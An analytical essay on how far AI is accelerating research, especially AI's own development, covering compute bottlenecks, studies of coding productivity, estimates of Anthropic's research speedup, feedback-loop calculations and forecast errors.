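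Both replies are weaker if some gains depend on scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. A lab that compared the two designs only at the small scale where they perform equally well would have seen no reason to switch. Tests at several small scales would have revealed the trend, so extrapolation can work if the trend continues. If much of the measured progress came from running a few ideas on ever more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the historical record doesn't show that discovery kept its pace over the past decade while large experiments became scarcer.

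Davidson bases his own estimate of the elasticity on the maximum speed he finds plausible. Unlimited researchers with fixed chips could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, make every piece of code more efficient and design better algorithms. He therefore finds a limit below 10 times today's speed implausible and somewhat doubts any limit below 30 times. With equal weights, a limit above about 30 requires an elasticity above 0.83.

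The maximum speed depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.83, it is about 32 times today's speed if compute makes up half of research costs, about 3,000 times if compute makes up a fifth, and only three times if compute makes up four fifths. So a sceptic could accept Davidson's elasticity and still expect a low maximum speed, if AI companies spend most of their research budgets on chips. And someone who shares his intuition about speed could accept an elasticity of 0.68, well within the economists' range, if compute is only a fifth of costs.

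He also questions whether research has weak links in the way production does. A lab needs only one successful route to better AI, whereas a factory can't run without every essential task. Researchers could concentrate on whichever route uses the least compute, such as building better tools around existing models or training on new data that those models help produce. But each route still has to be tested, and one that yields gains for little compute at first may stop doing so.

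Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines it as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in under a year, with no new hardware. The choice of elasticity within his preferred range, 0.83 to 1, matters little at first but much more as research labour grows. With 100 times the labour, progress is 6 times as fast at the bottom of the range and 10 times as fast at the top. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 20 times as fast at the bottom and 316 times at the top. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI companies are too far apart to show whether his range is right.

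OpenAI had to redirect some of its compute in August 2026, when it restricted work on its strongest model, Astra, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments worth running, which fits Davidson's view, although the figures don't show how much they learned from those experiments. One would also expect such rapid reuse if chips were scarce.

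### Waiting for training runs and data

Even well-chosen experiments take time. If each generation of AI researchers comes from a three-month training run, only four generations fit into Davidson's one-year explosion, and each has to improve effective compute about 18-fold. With one-month runs, twelve generations fit, and each needs a 2.6-fold gain.

More efficient algorithms can shorten a training run, because a lab can reproduce the same model with less computation. But the lab then has to choose between a faster run and a better model. It can also give a finished model better tools or instructions without retraining it, though nobody knows how much these alone could improve it.

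Data could run short too. Forethought argues that software progress already means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, so it doesn't depend on ever more data. An algorithm that learned efficiently inside a data centre would very likely also work on real-world tasks. But this argument is about learning, and someone still has to observe a rare physical process to get the first useful examples of it.

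### From data centres to laboratories

Fields differ in how much of their work has to happen outside a computer.

| Field | What researchers wait for | A way to wait less | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proofs and their checking | Proofs that a computer can check | Understanding results and judging their importance |
| AI software | Experiments and training runs | Smaller tests, early stopping, efficient code | Confirming gains at full scale |
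| Materials | Making and measuring samples | Simulation, and ranking candidates before tests | Materials unlike those in past data |
| Biology | Growth of cells and animals, skilled handling | Predicting structures or effects first | Living processes that predictions miss |
| Drug trials | Patients' responses | Choosing better drugs to test, earlier measures of success | Benefits and harms that appear late |

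The gain from choosing better experiments is also limited. If a lab tests 100 materials a year and one works, it makes one discovery a year. If AI ranks the candidates well enough that one in ten works, the lab makes ten. Perfect ranking would give it 100, and any further gain would require faster or cheaper tests. Similarly, if one drug in ten succeeds in trials, perfect selection multiplies successes by ten at most, and each trial still takes just as long.

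According to research reviewed by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI can rank molecules and materials before costly tests, but it helps most with drugs of medium novelty and in firms that know the field well enough to recognise false leads. A 2023 study in their review found that generative AI could help with materials science problems but struggled with complicated ones that needed specialist knowledge, though today's models may do better.

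Theory or prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave biologists structures that no one had measured. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that basic research on those proteins then increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. The predictions replaced one slow step and gave scientists more reason to do the next, which often requires laboratory work. AlphaFold2 also learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and many biological questions have no comparable collection of data.

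Most of these physical delays are outside the loop that improves AI. Chips are an important exception, because they depend on materials, machines and factories.

### Mathematics after the experiments are gone

Mathematics needs hardly any physical work, so it shows what happens to research when the delays of physical work disappear. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, largely produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

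Checking the manuscripts took longer. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument they all depended on. The company revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

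If each of the 372 groups has one main result, roughly 216 of those results have no computer-checked proof. A specialist who spent a month on each would need 18 years to check them. AI can reduce this work by translating more proofs into Lean. OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, took 88 hours of work on the solution and then 17 hours of translation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

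However, even a flawless Lean proof leaves work for people. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the problem is probably not fatal. But anyone who wants to use the paper's argument still can't rely on the computer's check.

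Lean also doesn't check whether a result was worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the questions were so specialised that some mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the suspicion is right, AI has begun to choose its own problems, but one expert's reading of thirty papers is too little evidence to judge how well it chooses.

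### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for the same tasks, which included growing cells. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

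The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the combined data estimated that the AI group was 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. So few people completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The contrast between the trial and OpenAI's mathematics suggests that good written advice doesn't quickly make up for missing practical skill. But part of the contrast may be due to older models, because the novices used ones from mid-2025, more than a year before the mathematics release. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps experienced biologists, who can already handle cells and would know which advice to ignore.

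### Knowing when an idea has failed

AI research itself can also stall for lack of judgement when compute is plentiful. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, rented chips and web access. One of the researchers behind each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

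The agents themselves repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Even their first ideas resembled those of the original authors.

The agents failed mostly in deciding what to do with the results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers then criticised the drafts for many of the reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, but they needed to rethink the project.

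More compute probably wouldn't have fixed either paper, because both agents left over half of their budget for AI use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the results. AI might speed up its own development a great deal without doing this kind of research, if most of the gains come from improving a score a computer can measure.

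The AI reviews point to a possible way round the weakness. If models can recognise good research better than they can do it, developers could use those reviews to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

OpenAI's internal figures also show agents doing much of the work under human direction. By mid-August 2026, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

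Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The share of text understates the importance of any planning they did, because a decision to drop a project might take only a sentence. It also doesn't show which decisions AI would make badly and which ones people prefer to make themselves.

This need for help slows research more when each intervention takes longer. If every six-hour task needs 15 minutes of a person's attention, one researcher can oversee 32 tasks in a working day, equal to 24 days of unaided work. If judging each result takes two hours, the researcher can oversee only four tasks, equal to three days of work. Open-ended research may be slowed even more, because an expert needs days to review a single paper properly using Kirgis and colleagues' method.

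## How much of AI's task-level gains reached final output by 2026

Software is the best place to check how much of a gain in individual tasks reaches the finished product, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. A programmer writes lines of code, saves related changes together as a "commit", and submits them to colleagues in a "pull request". Someone reviews the request and, if the code is good enough, merges it into the main program. The team periodically packages the program as a release for users.

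### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year of June 2025. The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

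AI probably doesn't account for all of that. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used the tools more. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods give average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. These methods may understate the effect, because they treat the company's steep rise in early 2026 as a change over time unrelated to AI. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

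The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

The pressure then moved to review. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

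The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so if 21% of them received a comment, the number with comments rose only about 1.7-fold. Output could have grown only that much if the company had kept the old proportion, but it avoided this bottleneck by changing the procedure.

It is unclear whether this lowered quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, and bug fixes didn't follow AI-written changes unusually often. But these measures miss many defects, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company didn't limit developers' spending on AI, so He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

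Human review hasn't declined equally everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without visible AI use, and the rate for those with visible AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for most of it.

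### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through to release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

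The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that developers supervise as they work, and agents that work alone. A fourfold gain counts as two doublings.

| Stage | Output relative to before AI | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 4.1 |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.5 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
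| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 0.6 |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 0.4 |

About half of the gain disappears between lines of code and files. Some of that loss may not reflect a bottleneck, since AI can use more lines to do the same job. More than half of the gain that reaches pull requests then disappears before the next stage. In Demirer and colleagues' model, direct help from AI also ends at this point. Agents can produce whole pull requests, but people still have to organise projects and prepare releases.

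The gains shrink further when the software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

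The study covers only public code, and its release figures leave out developers who had made no releases in the weeks before they adopted AI. This excludes anyone whose first release was possible only because of AI, and it leaves 7,335 of the 57,377 adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent in that part of the analysis.

The results are also averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. However, adopting two coding tools that don't use AI had very small effects under the same method, so the large gains probably don't come just from developers adopting tools when they are about to get busy.

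### What the aggregation rules would have predicted

These results make it possible to test the rules for combining tasks. Suppose pull requests become A times as plentiful while the human work of turning them into releases stays the same. Under a CES function, Demirer and colleagues show that releases rise by a factor of:

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the initial weight of pull requests in producing releases. The table sets θ to one half and, for the sequence rule, assumes that each stage takes half of the total time.

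| Rule | Releases after a 2.5-fold rise in pull requests | Releases with unlimited pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring product, with no upper limit | 2.5 times | Unlimited |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.58 times | Unlimited |
| Stages in sequence | 1.43 times | 2 times |
| CES, σ = 0.25 | 1.23 times | 1.26 times |
| Strict minimum, with human work already the limit | No change | No change |

Releases rose 1.3-fold. The product rule predicts a much larger rise and the strict minimum a smaller one, but the other rules are hard to tell apart because nobody has measured their weights. For example, the sequence rule gives 1.3 if producing pull requests takes 38% of the time, and Cobb–Douglas gives the same result if its weight is 29%.

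Demirer and colleagues use the whole chain to estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. Autocomplete is a fairly clean test because it directly helps only with writing code. It raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights at each stage, the same fraction of the gain, measured in doublings, would survive every step. Instead, about 51% survived each of the two steps from lines to commits, and about 68% survived each of the three steps from commits to releases. A σ below one produces this pattern because most of a large surplus is wasted at the first bottleneck, and the small gain that remains passes through later steps more easily.

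But the weights may well differ between stages, and then a higher σ could also fit. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3 and releases by 1.1. For supervised agents the figures were 8.4 and 1.2, and for all the tools together they were 17.3 and 1.3. A Cobb–Douglas function in which code has an exponent between 0.08 and 0.09 fits all three pairs. This function sets no ceiling on releases, but under it another tenfold increase in code would raise them by only about a fifth. So the evidence for a small gain in final output is much stronger than the evidence for a σ of 0.25.

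### A lasting bottleneck or a delay?

The same gap could appear if releases take time. Demirer and colleagues' event study tracks developers for 30 weeks after adoption. If a typical project needs a year of work before its first release, much of the extra code written in those weeks would reach users only later. Releases should then eventually catch up with pull requests, whereas they should stay well behind if human work is a lasting bottleneck.

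He and colleagues found some evidence that the gains from AI are delayed. In their month-by-month analysis, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and twice its earlier level after nine. AI also raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. If old code is the obstacle, companies can replace it, though this may take years.

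Learning to use the tools is only part of the explanation. Even if developers finish many more apps next year, people will have no more time to use them. Total use may hardly rise, though a new app can still be valuable if it replaces a worse one.

### Anthropic's own figures

AI companies report still larger changes in how tasks get done. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

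Neither percentage measures speed. Suppose a research task takes ten hours, four of them spent writing code. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly and nothing else changes, the task takes 6.8 hours, so research is about 1.5 times as fast. Time spent instructing the AI and checking its work would reduce the gain.

Anthropic's public estimates of its speedup were much lower than its figures for code. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true factor could exceed two. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put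 the speedup at 1.5 or more.

### METR's assessment

METR, an outside evaluation group, then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the company's data and holding about fifteen interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

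The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's version includes unreleased models, which helps explain why the public index showed no such acceleration up to September.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

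METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, which is close to Anthropic's private estimate from August.

It is also far below what employees report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The lower figure and the 12-fold figure could both be right, because if AI made half of all research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be about 1.85 times as fast.

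But the productivity figures come from interviews and informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys for its sample size, framing and question design, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. If employees greatly overestimate their own gains, the drop from task-level gains to output gains is smaller than it looks.

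METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check the conclusion, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He defends the redactions partly by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster.

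The economist Robin Hanson is not persuaded that the doubling will last or matter much outside AI companies. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he lists other possible explanations, including a one-time jump, training aimed at the benchmarks, and a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning. A one-time jump worth a year of progress, followed by a year at the old pace, would also produce two years of progress in one year.

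Hanson also notes that total pay for programmers hasn't noticeably risen, as he would expect if AI had made them much more productive. A reader of the blog replied that coding agents have been clearly useful for only about a year, and that most companies haven't yet been through a full round of annual reviews and hiring plans. That is a fair objection to using pay as evidence so soon, but it doesn't help explain why people aren't using more new apps.

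### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A faster pace doesn't necessarily mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, calculate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three elasticities, each of which measures how strongly one quantity responds to another:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms

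As before, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is one. They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They estimate how much capability improves with better algorithms from the historical link between training compute and the Epoch index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

With a return of one, research effort has to double each time algorithms become twice as efficient, or progress slows. AI would have to supply that doubling over 4.5 points, hence their threshold of about 15% more research productivity per point.

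Nobody has measured how much productivity rises per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives an estimate of 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points make research 48% more productive instead of 100%, and the strength of the loop is 0.56. They think even this is probably too high, because engineers tend to overstate their gains and research depends on chips as well as people.

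METR's results suggest a much weaker loop. If research is 1.8 times as productive instead of four times, and the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, the gain is about 4% a point and the loop's strength falls to 0.24. But this also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models, or 2.5-fold for the largest, up to tenfold.

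| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Loop strength if AI has made research 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI has made research 1.8 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.50 |

The loop would already sustain itself if the highest estimates of both quantities were right. This seems unlikely given METR's figure, but it shows that the calculation puts the loop close to the threshold for sustaining itself.

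An average can also hide a recent increase. If each of the first ten points raised productivity by 4% and each of the last six by 18%, the total would still be fourfold, but the loop would now be above its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite two signs that AI is helping more. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

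OpenAI's figure may also imply that the return to research has fallen below one. That would be the case if research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year but algorithms aren't improving that fast. AI would then have to help more to keep the feedback loop at the same strength.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient nearly halves the total cost, but even unlimited further improvement would cut the remaining cost by only about 1%.

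## Observations that would reveal the direction of the net bias

People who disagree strongly about AI's long-run effects can predict almost the same near future. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, permanent weak links make no visible difference to growth for about 75 years. Even the acceleration would be hard to detect in GDP data, because the growth rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points per decade. If annual growth varies randomly by two points, a ten-year average is uncertain by about 0.6 points, which is several times larger than that rise.

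A weak link has little effect until other tasks have moved far ahead of it. Suppose there are ten equal tasks, σ is 0.3, and workers can't move between tasks. If nine tasks improve by 10% and the tenth doesn't, output rises by 8.8%, compared with 10% if all ten improved. If the nine improve tenfold, output rises 2.6-fold instead of tenfold.

Faster scenarios are easier to check. In Jones's May slides, growth reaches 7.3% by 2030 if machines everywhere improve like computers, so GDP data could count against that scenario fairly soon. Data on AI capability should give an answer sooner than GDP, but perhaps not very soon. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI Futures Model*, guesses in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that data up to the end of 2026 won't show with much confidence whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

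Four other kinds of evidence could help. The table shows what each view predicts relative to a takeoff model fixed in advance.

| Evidence | Frictions compound into a large slowdown | Omissions offset one another | Accelerants dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shares | Spending moves to the remaining human tasks faster than the model predicts | Spending moves about as predicted | Spending stays with automated tasks, or machines take over the bottlenecks |
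| Forecast errors | Progress keeps falling short of the forecast | Errors centre on zero | Progress keeps beating the forecast |
| Sudden loss of an input | Progress falls more than predicted | Progress falls about as predicted | Researchers soon find substitutes |
| Dated list of omissions | Frictions are larger than expected and accelerants don't relieve them | The combined effect is close to zero | Accelerants, including unexpected ones, are larger |

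### Where the money goes

When a task gets cheaper, spending on it can rise or fall, depending on σ. If its price relative to everything else falls to a fraction p of the old level, the ratio of spending on it to all other spending is multiplied by p^(1 − σ). The next table shows this for a task that starts at 10% of costs.

| σ | Share of costs after the price halves | Share after a tenfold fall in price |
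|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.67 | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 26% |

Davidson's model uses a σ of two thirds, so it already predicts that some spending will shift away from automated tasks. Only a larger shift would suggest that the model's bottlenecks are too weak.

Computers have been getting cheaper for long enough to serve as an example. Their share of income in US private business rose in the late 1990s and has since fallen below where it started. An economist who ran this test in 2000 would have seen spending rise as prices fell and concluded that σ was above one, but the following decades reversed that result. A few years of data on AI could mislead us in the same way, because firms may still be finding the first good uses for it.

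The figures come from statistics published in 2024, so they do not include most of the recent spending on AI data centres. A new rise in the share could mean that firms have found valuable uses for AI, or only that investors have bought chips hoping such uses will be found.

The test has to follow a fixed set of tasks, because capital's total share of income can stay steady even when weak-link effects are strong. Automating new tasks raises that share, while the falling cost of tasks already automated lowers it.

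Pay in occupations exposed to AI gives mixed evidence so far. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today and that they earn more, which he attributes to their doing other tasks besides reading scans. That fits the weak-links view, but his slides give no figures, and growing demand for scans could have the same effect without AI.

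Programmers' pay is harder to interpret. Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that their total pay should have risen, but this depends on how much extra software people want. If programmers become twice as productive and σ is 0.5, customers buy about 1.4 times as much code but spend 29% less on it. Flat pay could therefore mean that AI hasn't helped much, or that it has helped but demand for code is limited. Some of the money now goes to AI companies instead of programmers, so a proper test would count payments to both.

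Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the early findings "weak signals", partly because they can change with the measure of AI exposure. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can work remotely, and how much tariffs or immigration affect them.

Labour economists could run the cost-share test by extending work such as the Chicago Fed's *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026). It links a 2017 estimate of which jobs computers might take over, and newer scores based on use of Microsoft's Copilot, to official employment and wage data for 2019 to 2024. Researchers would need to add later years, what firms pay for AI, and the price of a comparable piece of finished work, such as a reviewed contract, including the time people spend checking it. AI companies have some of the usage data, but their customers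 would have to supply the prices of finished work.

If a fixed set of tasks became ten times cheaper and kept its share of costs for a decade, a σ of 0.3 would be hard to defend for those tasks. If its share instead fell by more than three quarters, a model with a σ of two thirds would look too fast.

### Forecast errors

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August 2026 it raised the estimate to 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. At 75%, an event two years into the scenario would happen after two years and eight months.

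The score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace.

The errors also went in both directions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

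The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI software research received one of the worst scores, partly because its starting estimate was too high. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project explained that new evidence had lowered the starting figure, so its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes researchers 1.2 times as fast and expects 1.4 times a year later. If the true figures are 1.0 and 1.2, the predicted improvement happened in full, but it looks like no progress when measured from the original estimate.

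Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had already found that experts and experienced forecasters underestimated progress on the earlier benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

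A different group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a 2025 survey was close on four benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

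A scenario that was too fast and experts who were too slow are not evidence that the omissions cancel, because the errors come from different forecasts. Most of the experts weren't using a takeoff model, so their errors aren't evidence of what such a model left out. An average of the forecasts could be right even if no single model's omissions cancel, and it also depends on which forecasts someone chooses to include.

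A wrong input can also be mistaken for an omission. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that compounds to a 65-fold difference. Several smaller errors were in the same direction.

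A fair test would be to take an old model, replace its inputs with the actual values, and measure the remaining error. The groups that maintain these models could do this, ideally with someone else grading the results. They would need much better measurements of how much AI speeds up research, as well as data on AI companies' spending on researchers and experiments.

They would also need several years of data. Suppose a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and the true pace is 75% of the model's. A dozen independent predictions would be enough to detect this bias. But predictions about the same year aren't independent, because a single breakthrough affects many of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, fifteen predictions provide only about as much information as three independent ones, and no number of predictions about a single year would be enough.

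The AI Futures Project's revisions show why one shouldn't rely on a single date, since they moved the forecast start of takeoff earlier but also made takeoff longer. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update then slowed the model's takeoff somewhat by including the time needed for training runs, a friction that earlier versions had left out.

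If several models with corrected inputs kept predicting progress a third too fast, that would be good evidence of missing frictions. The evidence would be stronger if the error grew as AI did more of the research, because calibrating a model to slower years can hide delays of fixed length. Errors centred on zero during a period of ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence that the omissions will still cancel during a takeoff.

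### Losing an input suddenly

A shortage of chips or a pause in training could show how heavily research depends on one input. The size of the shock matters a lot. The next table holds the number of researchers fixed and uses a CES function with equal weights for compute and researchers.

| σ | Pace of research with half the compute | Pace with a tenth of the compute | Speedup from ten times the researchers, with compute fixed |
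|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | None |
| 0.3 | 62% | 13% | 1.3-fold |
| 0.67 | 69% | 23% | 2.3-fold |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 3.2-fold |
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 4.6-fold |

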